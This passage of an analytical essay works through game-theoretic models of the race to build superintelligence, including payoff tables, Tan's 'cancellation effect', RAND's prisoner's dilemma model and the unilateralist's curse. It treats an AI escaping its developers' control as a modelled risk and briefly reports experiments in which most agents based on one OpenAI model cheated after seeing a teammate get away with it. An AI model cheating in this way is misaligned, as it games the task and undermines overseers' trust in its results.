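Joint restraint is an equilibrium, but each side should risk it only if it is confident enough that the other will hold back. The arithmetic below uses only the payoffs in the table, but it is not Papenhausen's.

At p = 20%, racing is a mistake if the rival holds back, and it costs us 1 (−1 rather than 0). Holding back is a mistake if the rival races, and it costs us 0.8 (−2.6 rather than −1.8). Let r be the probability that the rival holds back. Restraint is the better bet if r × 1 is greater than (1 − r) × 0.8, which means that r has to be above 0.8/1.8, or about 44%. When L = −W, the general rule is that restraint pays if

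r > (1 − p)W / pD

The required confidence falls quickly as p rises:

| p | How sure we must be that the rival will hold back |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 30% | 26% |
| 50% | 11% |

When p is just above the crossover, p*, joint restraint is an equilibrium, but the slightest doubt that the rival will hold back would destroy it. At p = 50%, a side should hold back even if it sees only a one-in-eight chance that its rival will do the same. On these numbers, p has to be nearly twice p* before a side can hold back if it sees only an even chance that its rival will. Advocates of an agreement sometimes write as if crossing p* were enough.

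Fear of the rival matters again here. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good (L = −3), the crossover would stay at 10%, but the confidence required at p = 20% would rise from 44% to 62%. The good equilibrium would still exist but be harder to reach.

### Racing when there is no race to win

Katja Grace, who led the expert survey described earlier, had been making a similar case for several years. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) starts with an ordinary arms race in which weapons cost 1 and the better-armed side takes 10 from the other. In a second game, which Grace calls a suicide race, everyone loses everything if anyone builds, so nobody has a reason to build just because others are building. A third game mixes the two, with a 50% chance of disaster if anyone builds. On average, a side that builds alone gets −1, two sides that both build get −6 each, and a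 side that holds back while the other builds gets −10. The best choice is again to do what the other side does. The gain from winning equals the loss from disaster in this example, so the crossover is at 50%, and the cost of building makes the game a stag hunt.

Grace took the argument to a wider audience in Time magazine in 2023. Grace wrote that somebody can at least win a classic arms race, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI. Grace compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by walking carefully, but one person thinks that another, Bob, might sprint, and that it would be better to sprint first and more carefully than Bob.

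Companies and countries are racing to build AI, and say so, but *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that this doesn't show racing is a good way to get what they want. Grace compares them to chess champions who play furiously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Grace also compares them to several cities, each hurrying to drag a wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies can get one, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers.

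The distinction matters for the replacement argument, in which the race is the justification for putting other people at risk and for dismissing coordination. Both justifications hold only if racing is in the racers' interest. If the racers have misjudged their interests, somebody might persuade them to stop. But even if a rival is racing by mistake, the other side might have to race as well, for the reason shown in the table.

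### When restraint means going slower

In Papenhausen's game, holding back means not building a superintelligence at all. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model a milder kind of restraint in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American research organisation RAND. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. In their model, one of two countries is certain to develop AGI, and each chooses either a baseline pace or a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk.

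The country that comes first gets A, and the other gets B. If one country accelerates and the other does not, the slower one still has a chance x of coming first. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which covers misuse and war as well as loss of control. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left-hand side is what a country gains by accelerating alone. Its chance of coming first rises by 0.5 − x, and coming first is worth A − B more than coming second. Suppose first place is worth 10, second place is worth 2, and x is 25%. Accelerating alone then gains 2. If c is 1, both countries accelerate, although both would prefer the baseline pace. If c is 3, neither gains by accelerating alone, so it is an equilibrium for both to keep the baseline pace. It is also an equilibrium for both to accelerate. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and its payoffs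 follow the same pattern as a stag hunt.

In both models, the choice to race therefore depends on whether the private gain from racing exceeds the shared loss. In the RAND inequality, a worse outcome for coming second increases A − B and makes a prisoner's dilemma more likely, whereas L has no effect on Papenhausen's crossover. The models differ here because restraint in Papenhausen's means that nobody builds, so a cautious side has nothing to fear from a cautious rival. In RAND's, everybody goes slower but somebody still comes first, and it may be the rival. Amodei's proposal for pacing would also slow development rather than stop it.

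Suppose we change Papenhausen's game so that both sides pause for some years, then build with even odds of winning and a lower p. As before, W is 1, L is −1, D is 9, and p is 20% today, so racing alone now is worth −1. The pause is stable only if it brings p below about 11%. If it brought p down only to 15%, it would be worth −1.35 to each side. That is better than the −1.8 they would get by racing each other now, but each could get −1 by cheating while the other paused, so they would be back in a prisoner's dilemma. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, even a pause that removed the risk entirely would leave each side no better off than racing alone today. A temporary pause requires less of governments than a ban does, but on these numbers it gives them more reason to cheat unless safety research greatly reduces the risk during the pause.

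Countries can change course, so Abraham and colleagues also consider a repeated game in which AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and countries earn returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. In the example with c at 1, suppose there is a 10% chance of AGI arriving in each round. Both countries will then stay at the slower pace if doing so earns each of them about 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, the slower pace has to earn each of them 1 more per round. Countries could also threaten to accelerate forever if the other side cheats, but such threats work only if they can detect cheating and expect enough rounds to be left for the punishment to hurt. The threats therefore give little protection to a government that expects superintelligence within two or three years. A later RAND model, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General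 Intelligence* (2026), adds dangers that accumulate over time, which could also create conditions for cooperation.

In the first RAND model, the country that comes first receives the prize, A, and then loses c if there is a disaster, even if the disaster is that its AI has escaped. This fits loss of control badly, because a country whose AI has escaped would not have the prize. To represent that outcome, c has to be large enough to cancel A as well as cover the damage. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the catastrophic risk and the rewards as independent, and that linking them could change what countries choose.

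### Unequal odds and a second AI

Papenhausen's crossover does not depend on each side having an even chance in a joint race, because a side that races alone always comes first. But the odds do affect how willing each side is to agree to restraint. Suppose one side, the favourite, would win a joint race 80% of the time. At p = 5% it can expect 0.12 from joint racing and 0 from joint restraint, so it would reject an agreement even with a perfectly trustworthy rival. Game theorists call this deadlock. At p = 20% the favourite would prefer joint restraint, but it would need to be 56% sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself, while the underdog would need to be only 24% sure.

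Deadlock can also arise when losing is less bad than winning is good. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses payoffs of this type. In each round, two developers get 2 each if both cut corners and 1 each if both are careful, so without danger there would be no dilemma. But cutting corners also builds up a risk of disaster. Once the maximum risk is above about 13%, both do better over the whole race by being careful, even though cutting corners still gives more in every round. Each developer in that game runs its own risk. If the risk were shared, each would have a further reason to want the other to be careful.

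Papenhausen also assumes that only the first superintelligence matters, because it can defeat any later one or prevent anyone from building one. Gwern's question about what the winner would actually do next gives reason to doubt this. If the loser finishes its AI too, and that AI is just as likely to escape and do the same damage, then there are two chances of disaster when both sides race. At p = 20% the total risk is 36%, and each side can expect −3.24, which is worse than the −2.6 it would get by holding back alone.

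Papenhausen discusses this possibility in reply to a reader and calls the result a harmony game, in which joint restraint is the only equilibrium. With the numbers used here, the harmony game would begin at a p of about 11%, so the game would be a stag hunt only between 10% and 11%. That is an extreme case, since a winner in control of a superintelligence would presumably use it to stop the second one. If the winner succeeded half the time, the harmony game would begin at about 22%. A later AI under human control could also conceivably repair some of the damage done by an earlier one that escaped, which would make D smaller and racing more attractive.

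### Two sides that disagree about the danger

The models so far give both sides the same estimate of p, which is probably their least realistic assumption. The experts' estimates differ enormously, and there is no reason to expect Washington and Beijing, or two rival companies, to agree more closely.

Suppose we put p at 20% and our rival puts it at 5%. The rival thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma and will race whatever we do. If we know this, our best reply is to race too, even though we think the joint race is worth −1.8 to each side. One optimist is enough to start a race between two players, and among half a dozen companies the most optimistic may set the pace for the rest.

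Even if both sides believed that p was 20%, each might think the other believed it was 5%, and so both would race. To avoid this, each has to know what the other believes, and know that the other knows it. Abraham and colleagues therefore expect incentives to keep favouring acceleration until countries can coordinate on the basis of common knowledge of the risks.

Each side therefore has a selfish reason to show its rival any good evidence that AI is hard to control. In both columns of the table, we do better when the rival holds back than when it races. The rival may suspect a trick, particularly if we keep building.

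### What a world without superintelligence is worth

Scoring joint restraint at 0 is only a convention, but it makes waiting look harmless. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher long known for warning about human extinction, argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that without superintelligence, people alive today will die of something else, usually within a few decades. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

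The simplest version of the argument counts years of life. Without superintelligence, people alive today have on average about 40 years left. If a controlled superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching one therefore raises life expectancy if (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any p below 97%. The formula for p* gives the same threshold, since success adds 1,360 years (W) and failure takes away 40 (D), making W/(W + D) equal to 1,360/1,400. The threshold depends heavily on the size of the gain, and would be 33% if success added only 20 years.

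With W that much larger than D, most of the experts' estimates of p would fall below the crossover, and the race would no longer be a stag hunt. A reader of Papenhausen's essay similarly objected that winning might be at least as good as doom is bad. The reader doubted that people in power reason about the whole future in this way, but thought they might well care about not dying of old age.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom replies that most people would reject the gamble, and would not accept even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and people's concern for them, and does not discuss whether humanity should consent before anyone takes such a risk on its behalf. Bostrom does say that his paper considers only the interests of people who already exist. The paper is therefore a fair account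 of one thing at stake, but a poor guide for anyone who cares what happens after their own death.

The life-extension argument also supports building superintelligence more strongly than it supports racing to build it first. A rival's obedient superintelligence could cure ageing too. Unless the rival kept the cure to itself, L would be positive and perhaps not far below W, and someone who mainly wanted to live longer would have little reason to care which side came first. Bostrom also doesn't recommend building as fast as possible in every case. In his models, some delay is often best when safety research is making progress, though typically no more than a few years. For many parameter settings, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

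The people who decide may still weigh W and D differently from everyone else. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk. Grace wrote in Time that most people may not much care whether Meta beats Microsoft, while researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune might care a great deal. A chief executive for whom W equals D is in a prisoner's dilemma at any p below 50%. Citizens of the same country who think D is nine times W would want their side to match a rival's restraint at any p above 10%.

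## If the rival will race regardless

Being willing to match a rival's restraint does not help if the rival shows none. Many people who favour racing accept that joint restraint would be better, but they are sure the other side will build the AI anyway. They argue that our choice then has no effect on whether everyone suffers the shared loss, so that loss should not affect our decision.

The payoffs given earlier support racing if the rival will race regardless. Our payoff then includes −pD whether we race or hold back, so D cancels when we subtract one payoff from the other, and racing is better by (1 − p)(W − L)/2. In the earlier example with p at 20%, that difference is 0.8, and it would still be 0.8 if D were 9,000 instead of 9.

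### A loss that cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a whole theory of the race on this subtraction. In Tan's model, two developers compete to deploy a powerful AI first. The leader pays a cost I and, if it keeps control of the AI, collects a prize V. In the simplest version the follower pays nothing and gets no share of the prize. If the AI escapes, each of them loses D. The expected values are:

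- leading: (1 − p)V − pD − I
- following: −pD

Leading is better than following whenever V is above I/(1 − p). Tan calls the disappearance of D the "cancellation effect". To illustrate it with made-up numbers, let p be 40%, I be 10 and V be 100:

| D | Value of leading | Value of following | Advantage of leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 50 | 30 | −20 | 50 |
| 500 | −150 | −200 | 50 |
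| 5,000 | −1,950 | −2,000 | 50 |

In the last two rows, leading beats following but is still far worse than nobody deploying, which counts as 0. Tan has two thresholds for V. Above the preemption threshold, I/(1 − p), a developer would rather lead than follow. Above the survival threshold, (I + pD)/(1 − p), it would also rather lead than have nobody deploy. With D at 500, the thresholds are about 17 and 350.

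For any prize between 17 and 350, a developer deploys even though it expects to lose, because it expects to lose more if its rival deploys. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, a version of the argument for general readers, places Washington and Beijing inside it. On this account, both know the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid of the other getting it first.

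Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that doesn't launch a first strike can expect to survive, so holding back is worth about 0, and the damage from a failed strike counts fully against striking. With the same numbers, a first strike would have to be worth 350 to make sense. In the AI race, holding back doesn't protect a developer from its rival's mistake, so the threshold falls to 17.

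The suicide region grows with D because each extra unit of D raises the survival threshold by p/(1 − p), which is two-thirds here, and leaves the preemption threshold unchanged. A worse catastrophe therefore makes more of the races that would have happened anyway bad for the racers, but it doesn't draw in anyone who would otherwise have stayed out.

The paper makes a mistake in stating when the region exists. Let S be the share of the prize that goes to the follower. Proposition 2 correctly requires the preemption threshold to be below the survival threshold, but then gives the condition as

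D > ((1 − p)(1 − 2S)V − I) / p

This cannot be right, because V appears in neither threshold. Solving the inequality for D gives

D > SI / ((1 − 2S)p)

for any S below one half. When S is 0, the printed condition says only that leading loses money at a particular V. The corrected one says that any D above zero creates a suicide region. If the follower gets 10% of the prize, D has to be above only about 3 in the example. The correction therefore makes Tan's main result slightly stronger. (Proposition 3 also subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order, but its conclusion that the region grows with D is correct.)

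The preemption threshold still depends on p, even though D drops out of the comparison. It is 100 at p = 90% and 1,000 at p = 99%, because a developer that will almost certainly lose control is very unlikely to collect the prize. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that p is close to 1 therefore has no reason to race even in Tan's model, provided that racing costs something. The threshold's dependence on p also weakens Tan's claim that "warning shots" (smaller AI disasters) would not slow the race. A warning shot that only convinced people that D was larger would leave the threshold unchanged, but one that convinced them that control was harder would raise it.

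Tan also does not show that joint restraint is impossible. His model starts after the race is under way and takes the rival's acceleration as given. He distinguishes it from the RAND report by Abraham and colleagues, which covers the choice before a race begins. We can therefore use the cancellation to decide how to respond to a rival that will certainly deploy, if the risk is the same whichever side deploys.

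### When holding back changes the risk

Suppose that the risk is p if we lead but only p′ if we hold back. Following is now worth −p′D, and leading is better only if

V > (I + (p − p′)D) / (1 − p)

Tan does not consider this case, but the algebra is the same as for his "saviour premium", the extra reason developers have to race if they think their own AI is safer than a rival's. The threshold again includes D, multiplied by the difference that our holding back makes.

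If holding back lowers the risk by five percentage points, from 40% to 35%, the threshold in the example rises from 17 to about 58. A fall of ten points raises it to 100, and removing the risk altogether would raise it to 350, the same as the survival threshold. So D has no effect on the threshold only when our choice doesn't change the risk at all. When D is larger, smaller changes in risk matter. If D were 50,000, a fall of a tenth of a percentage point would raise the threshold as much as a fall of ten points does when D is 500.

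This is a serious weakness in the argument for racing, because people who make it tend to assume that if we can't eliminate the risk, we can't affect it either. Grace's article in Time had already listed how much going slower improves safety among the factors that could change the strategic situation.

The cancellation also fails if losing control hurts the builder more than the rival. In Grace's analogy, soldiers hidden in a wooden horse would first attack the city that pulled it in. In Tan's example, if an escape harmed the builder by 100 more than it harmed the rival, the preemption threshold would rise from 17 to 83.

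Tan wants regulators to create such a difference. Developers would post capital in advance and forfeit it if they deployed an AI without an independent safety certificate. But to make the leader as cautious as a planner who counted both sides' losses, the sum would have to be 2D, twice the cost of global ruin, and Tan concedes that no company or state could post that much. Tan also proposes sharing the prize, which makes coming first less important. With the numbers used here, the follower would have to receive about 49% of it.

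How much one side's restraint lowers the total risk depends heavily on whether the first country to finish can end the danger from both projects. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works through a scenario in which the follower starts six months behind and races at full speed throughout. If the first to finish can end the danger, the chance of catastrophe is 80% when the leader races too, but 29% when the leader pauses for 12 months to work on safety and then resumes, still just ahead. If both projects run to completion whoever finishes first, the same pause lowers the chance only from 99% to 94%.

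These figures come from assumptions chosen to illustrate the model, so the size of the contrast matters more than the exact percentages. The leader in Gan's scenario also gives up less than a follower in Tan's, because the leader resumes in time to finish first.

The wrong kind of restraint could even increase the risk. Gan also tests a rule that slows the leader whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling. If the follower races and the first to finish ends the danger, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%. It slows the leader late in development, when the leader's AI is already highly capable, and this gives the follower time to catch up with a dangerous AI of its own. In the formula above, p′ is then larger than p, so D becomes a reason to race.

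### Risks that add up and risks that do not

Conitzer's essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors, offers a simpler way to think about what a second racer adds. In his game, each of two players decides whether to start the process. A player gains 1 by starting it and nothing if only the other does. Each process started causes expected damage of r to each player, so r measures the danger relative to the gain from racing.

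If the risks add up, two processes do twice the damage of one, and each player gets 1 − 2r when both race. If they do not add up, two processes are no more dangerous than one, and each gets 1 − r. The table shows what we get in Conitzer's examples:

| We | Our rival | Adding up, r = 1/4 | Adding up, r = 3/4 | Adding up, r = 3/2 | Not adding up, r = 3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| race | races | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 | −0.5 |
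| race | holds back | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| hold back | races | −0.25 | −0.75 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| hold back | holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the risks are additive and r is 1/4, both players race and are better off for it. When r is 3/4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When r is 3/2, neither player should race, whatever the other does, because a player's own process harms that player more than it helps.

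When the two sides' risks are not additive, the same danger of 3/2 produces a stag hunt. Against a rival that races, we get −0.5 by racing and −1.5 by holding back, because racing gives us the benefit and adds no damage. Conitzer thinks this is closer to the argument people give for going ahead.

He illustrates this with a house divided into two flats. The house may be built of extremely flammable materials, in which case a single candle in either flat will burn the whole house down. Both tenants like candles, though neither would risk lighting one if they lived there alone. But if one tenant lights candles every evening, the other can't save the house by giving them up, so it is an equilibrium for both to light them.

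Conitzer calls this situation crazy and wonders how two sensible people could have got into it. His best guess is that they used to light tiny candles, which never gave off enough heat to start a fire. Now the shops sell only very large ones, but each tenant still expects the other to keep lighting candles. AI developers may likewise be racing towards self-improving AI because they got used to racing when AI was less dangerous.

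The example assumes that the house is either flammable or not, and that if it is, one candle will set it on fire. In an ordinary house, where the danger is that somebody knocks a candle over, a second candle would add to the risk, so you would have a reason to put yours out whatever your neighbour did.

Conitzer suspects that the truth about AI lies somewhere between his two versions but does not work out the cases in between. They are easy to add. Let a be the damage that a second racer adds, as a fraction of the damage r from the first. When both race, each gets 1 − (1 + a)r. A player that holds back while the other races still gets −r, so restraint is better against a racing rival if

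a × r > 1

Conitzer's two versions are a = 1 and a = 0. Between them, the best choice depends on r as follows:

| a | Race whatever the rival does | Do what the rival does | Hold back whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | r below 1 | r above 1 | never |
| 0.1 | r below 1 | r from 1 to 10 | r above 10 |
| 0.25 | r below 1 | r from 1 to 4 | r above 4 |
| 0.5 | r below 1 | r from 1 to 2 | r above 2 |
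| 1 | r below 1 | – | r above 1 |

The condition is met when racing does us more extra damage than it gains us. The threshold derived from Tan's model is the same condition in other units. At V = 100, leading gains 50 over following, so racing stops being worthwhile if it adds more than ten percentage points to the risk of losing 500. In the harmony game in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a × r is also above 1.

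A large a is not enough if r is small. In one of Gan's examples, the chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither country races, 20% if one does and 40% if both do, so the second racer adds twice as much risk as the first. Racing is still the better response to a racing rival, because Gan sets the value of control at four times the value of survival without it. With the higher risks in Gan's main scenario, the leader would rather keep waiting even after catching its rival breaking an agreement to pause. After about six months of safety work, a race becomes safe enough that the leader would rather join it.

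### Whether two projects would fail for the same reason

Nobody has measured a, but we can say what it depends on. Suppose two projects both finish, and each has an independent 40% chance of losing control of its AI. The chance that at least one AI escapes is then 64%. The second project adds 24 percentage points to the first one's 40, so a is 0.6. If the winner keeps its prize only when neither AI escapes, the preemption threshold in Tan's game is about 361.

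Even with independent failures, a is below 1, because the second AI makes no difference if the first has already escaped. Howard Kunreuther of the Wharton School makes this point about disasters in general in Wharton Magazine's *At Risk*: "You can only die once." His example is the bomb that destroyed a Pan Am flight over Scotland in 1988, which came from a connecting airline with looser checks. An airline has less reason to screen its own passengers' bags if a bomb may arrive from another airline anyway. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extends the analysis to computer networks and vaccination, and gives conditions under which a change by some participants leads the rest to follow.

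For AI, this means a falls as the rival becomes more dangerous. If the rival has a 90% chance of losing control, an equally dangerous and independent project of our own raises the chance that at least one project loses control by only nine points, to 99%, so a is 0.1.

If the projects tend to fail together, a is even smaller. Suppose the rival has a 40% chance of losing control, but our AI has only a 10% chance of escaping if the rival's does not. Our project then adds six percentage points of risk, and a is 0.15. If the projects always fail together, a is 0, as in the case of the flammable house.

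There are good reasons to expect shared failures. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compared seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them, and tentatively concluded that many of the techniques have the same weaknesses. In their example, a developer relies on ten safeguards, each with a 10% chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if the safeguards always fail together.

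Dung and Mai consider a single developer, for whom shared weaknesses are bad news. For a country deciding whether to join a race, shared weaknesses mean that its own project would add less to the danger it already faces from its rival's. Many companies, for example, train models on people's judgements of the models' answers, which works only if people can recognise good behaviour. If people cannot judge a superintelligence's behaviour in one laboratory, they probably can't in another.

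The argument for racing relies twice on the similarity between rivals. Premise 2, that a rival will build the AI soon if we do not, is most believable when rivals use the same methods and hire the same people. Their AIs are also most likely to fail for the same reason under those conditions, which makes our own restraint worth less.

But current models do not all fail in the same way. In Vaid's experiments, most agents based on one OpenAI model cheated after seeing a teammate get away with it, while Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. That suggests *a* is above 0 for faults that careful training can remove. It is weaker evidence about a superintelligence, because nobody may know how to remove the faults that matter there.

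The second AI also adds risk only if it is finished, and a winner that keeps control of its own AI may stop the rival from finishing it, no matter how different the two projects' methods are.

### Whether a rival slows down when nobody chases it

Holding back can also lower the risk by changing what the rival does. If our racing makes the rival cut corners, the extra danger belongs in a, because it is part of the damage our decision to race causes. The argument for racing regardless assumes no such effect.

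Tan's own model gives a reason to doubt this. In discussing inspections, Tan says that a leader sure its rival could not deploy for a long time could wait until deployment was worthwhile in itself. In the example, a developer deploys once the prize is above 17 if a rival is close behind, but otherwise waits until the prize reaches 350.

Suppose the prize is 100 and we drop out in a way the rival can verify. A rival that puts p at 40% then does better by waiting, and while it waits we both get 0. Leading would have given us −150. Tan does not draw this conclusion, but it follows from his payoffs if the rival is racing only because we are.

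However, the rival has to share our view of the danger. Facing the same potential losses and gains, a rival that put p below 15% would think deployment worthwhile and go ahead without us. Our restraint would then have gained us only whatever safety benefit came from the rival's slower pace.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result, even though the danger in its model depends only on how advanced the leading firm is, so a second firm close behind adds none. Past a certain level of capability, a firm that sees its rival stop would rather stop too, because the extra profit from going further no longer justifies the risk. Each firm can therefore stop, knowing that the other will follow. This depends on each firm seeing at once what the other does and on both knowing that the other is rational. If news of a stop travels too slowly, there are equilibria in which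 neither ever stops. A later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), goes further and finds that greater danger favours restraint, the opposite of Tan's conclusion.

A rival may also slow down involuntarily when the leader does, because it has less to copy. In Gan's scenario, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's advances and only 19% from its own research. Gan did not measure that share but derived it largely from the assumption that a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. That is close to ChinaTalk's estimate for Chinese developers who could no longer follow American ones so closely. The follower would still catch up after a year and then continue on its own.

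## When one's own AI seems safer or a rival's victory seems worse

Someone who accepts that the winner may lose control of its AI can still have a reason to race. They may think that their own AI is less likely to escape than the rival's, or that life under a rival's obedient AI would be almost as bad as a world that no human group controls. Most of the calculations so far leave out these beliefs by giving both AIs the same chance of escaping and treating a rival's victory as a setback rather than a catastrophe.

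### A safer developer's reason to go first

Tan extends his model to a developer that considers its own AI safer. Let p_own be the chance that its AI escapes, and p_rival the chance that the rival's does. A developer that follows faces the rival's risk instead of its own, so it does better by leading whenever the prize V is above

(I − (p_rival − p_own)D) / (1 − p_own)

Tan calls (p_rival − p_own)D the "saviour premium". It is the expected loss that the developer prevents by getting there before its rival. In this table p_own is 40%, p_rival is 50% and I is 10:

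| D | Prize above which leading beats following | Prize above which leading beats nobody deploying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 17 |
| 50 | 8 | 50 |
| 100 | 0 | 83 |
| 500 | −67 | 350 |
| 5,000 | −817 | 3,350 |

At D = 500 the threshold for leading is negative, so the developer would deploy even for a worthless prize. It expects to lose 210 by deploying and 250 by letting its rival deploy. D cancelled out when the two risks were equal, but here a larger D lowers the threshold, so a developer that fears disaster more will deploy sooner.

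If the rival will certainly deploy and the developer is right about both risks, the reasoning is sound, and going first cuts everyone's chance of catastrophe from 50% to 40%. But the reasoning also applies when the difference in risk is tiny, because the threshold turns negative once the gap between the two risks exceeds I/D. That is 2 percentage points when D is 500 and 0.02 points when D is 50,000. Nobody can measure a gap that small between two AIs that do not exist yet, especially when experts disagree so widely about p.

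Being safer than a rival is also no reason to race against one that would hold back. In Papenhausen's game, a side that races alone faces only its own risk. If D is nine times W, racing alone beats joint restraint only if p_own is below 10%, whatever the rival's risk. Believing our own AI is safer does make restraint harder to reach, though. If we put our own risk at 20% and the rival's at 30%, we need to be 55% sure that the rival will hold back before we hold back ourselves, compared with 44% if both risks are 20%.

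### When both developers think they are the safer one

Suppose two developers each put their own risk at 40% and the other's at 50%. At most one of them is right, but both would give something up to go first.

Tan assumes that risk falls as developers spend longer on safety research. If each year of research halves the risk and both developers launch six months earlier, both risks rise by a factor of about 1.4. Each developer then puts its own risk at 57%, up from 40%, and its rival's at 71%, up from 50%. The gap grows from 10 points to 14, which gives each more reason to hurry. If the true risk was 50% for both, launching early out of concern for safety has raised it to 71%.

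Even if only one side hurries, cutting about four months of research would erase its safety advantage by raising its own risk to 50%, the level it feared from its rival.

Tan describes his formula as a version of the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) set out in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They imagine several agents, any one of whom could take a step that affects everybody. Each agent wants only what is best for all, estimates the step's value with some random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a single agent acts wrongly 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent acts wrongly is about 50% with four agents and 82% with ten.

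None of these agents is selfish, and their estimates are right on average, but the most optimistic agent decides for everyone. Similarly, the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the object's value. The same problem can block a treaty that every country has to ratify, because the country with the lowest opinion of it decides.

Bostrom and colleagues give an example from the early history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and cause an enormous explosion. He decided to tell nobody, but changed his mind when war broke out, because the Germans were probably working on a bomb. He told his colleagues, which led to Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, having decided that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that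 the United States would use the bomb to attack.

Tan's formula differs from the model of the curse, in which the step is worth the same whoever takes it. Tan's developers care about who deploys, and his formula leaves out errors of judgment and the number of agents. The two ideas are easy to combine, though. Suppose that five developers are equally safe, but each misjudges its own advantage by a random amount with a standard deviation of five percentage points. Each then has a 34% chance of thinking itself more than two points safer than its rivals, which at D = 500 is enough to make it deploy even if the prize is worthless. If their errors are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one of the five thinks so. Developers who have read the same arguments will share some of their errors, which would lower that figure.

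Agents can correct for the curse by asking what the step would be worth if everyone else's estimate were lower than their own, because their decision makes a difference only in that case. In one version of the model, an agent should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two agents, and above 1 when there are four. An AI developer making this correction would therefore assume that it is the most confident of its peers and demand a wider safety margin. Developers could also compare their evidence, but they keep much of it secret.

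### What the founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI said

Several leading AI companies began with some version of this belief. OpenAI wrote in its December 2015 founding statement that once human-level AI came within reach, it would be important to have a leading research institution able to "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". OpenAI hoped to become that institution.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* says the company's founders expected AI to have an impact comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions and were not confident that it would go well. Another Anthropic text, quoted by the forum commenter kouteiheika in December 2025, calls the company's strategy a "calculated bet". It says that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers focused on safety should be at the frontier rather than leave it to others.

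Tan reports that Elon Musk presented xAI as a correction to companies such as OpenAI and Google, whose AI he considered misaligned. Musk said xAI would build a "maximum truth-seeking AI".

Musk had helped to found OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders had worked there. Twice, then, people who doubted that the existing leaders were safe enough started another company, adding a competitor to the race. This is what the unilateralist's curse would lead us to expect, though it does not prove that either decision was wrong. A new company reduces the danger only if it is safer than whoever would have come first without it, by enough to make up for any extra hurry it causes.

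OpenAI's statement was about motives, and good motives do not by themselves make an AI easier to control. Anthropic's bet is closer to Tan's model and explicitly depends on premise 2, that somebody will build the AI anyway. Tan also quotes Amodei's aim of using a place at the frontier to "maximize leverage" over the industry's safety standards. That would lower p_rival, and a company might manage it without being the first to deploy a superintelligence.

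Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, accepts in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (2023) that we would want a company that knew how to align AI to beat companies that did not. He called the question academic at the time because nobody knew how. The question is less academic now that some developers' models behave better than others in tests like Vaid's, but nobody has shown that such differences would last up to superintelligence. The companies' actions since then are also better evidence than their founders' hopes.

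### A dictatorship that could last for ever

Aschenbrenner's 2024 case for an American lead gives the strongest reason to fear a rival whose AI does obey it. Dictators have always depended on soldiers, police and officials who might turn against them. He argues that a dictator with superintelligence could replace these people with robots that obey one person, and use loyal AIs with almost perfect lie detectors to check every citizen for dissent. Nobody could then organise a coup or an uprising, so the dictatorship might be permanent, unlike all past ones.

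Aschenbrenner says his fear does not depend on his own side having better values. He does not claim to know the right values, so he wants a world in which people can keep discovering and correcting their mistakes. A permanent dictatorship would end that for everyone outside the ruling group, and losing control of AI would end it for everyone.

In the notation, this argument pushes L down towards −D. It leaves the crossover p* where it was, so even someone who thinks a rival's victory as bad as losing control should prefer a reliable agreement to racing alone once p is above p*. What changes is how much trust such an agreement needs. With W at 1 and D at 9, we should hold back only if we are at least this sure that the rival will:

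| L | p = 20% | p = 30% | p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 44% | 26% | 11% |
| −3 | 62% | 41% | 20% |
| −5 | 71% | 51% | 27% |
| −9 | 80% | 64% | 38% |

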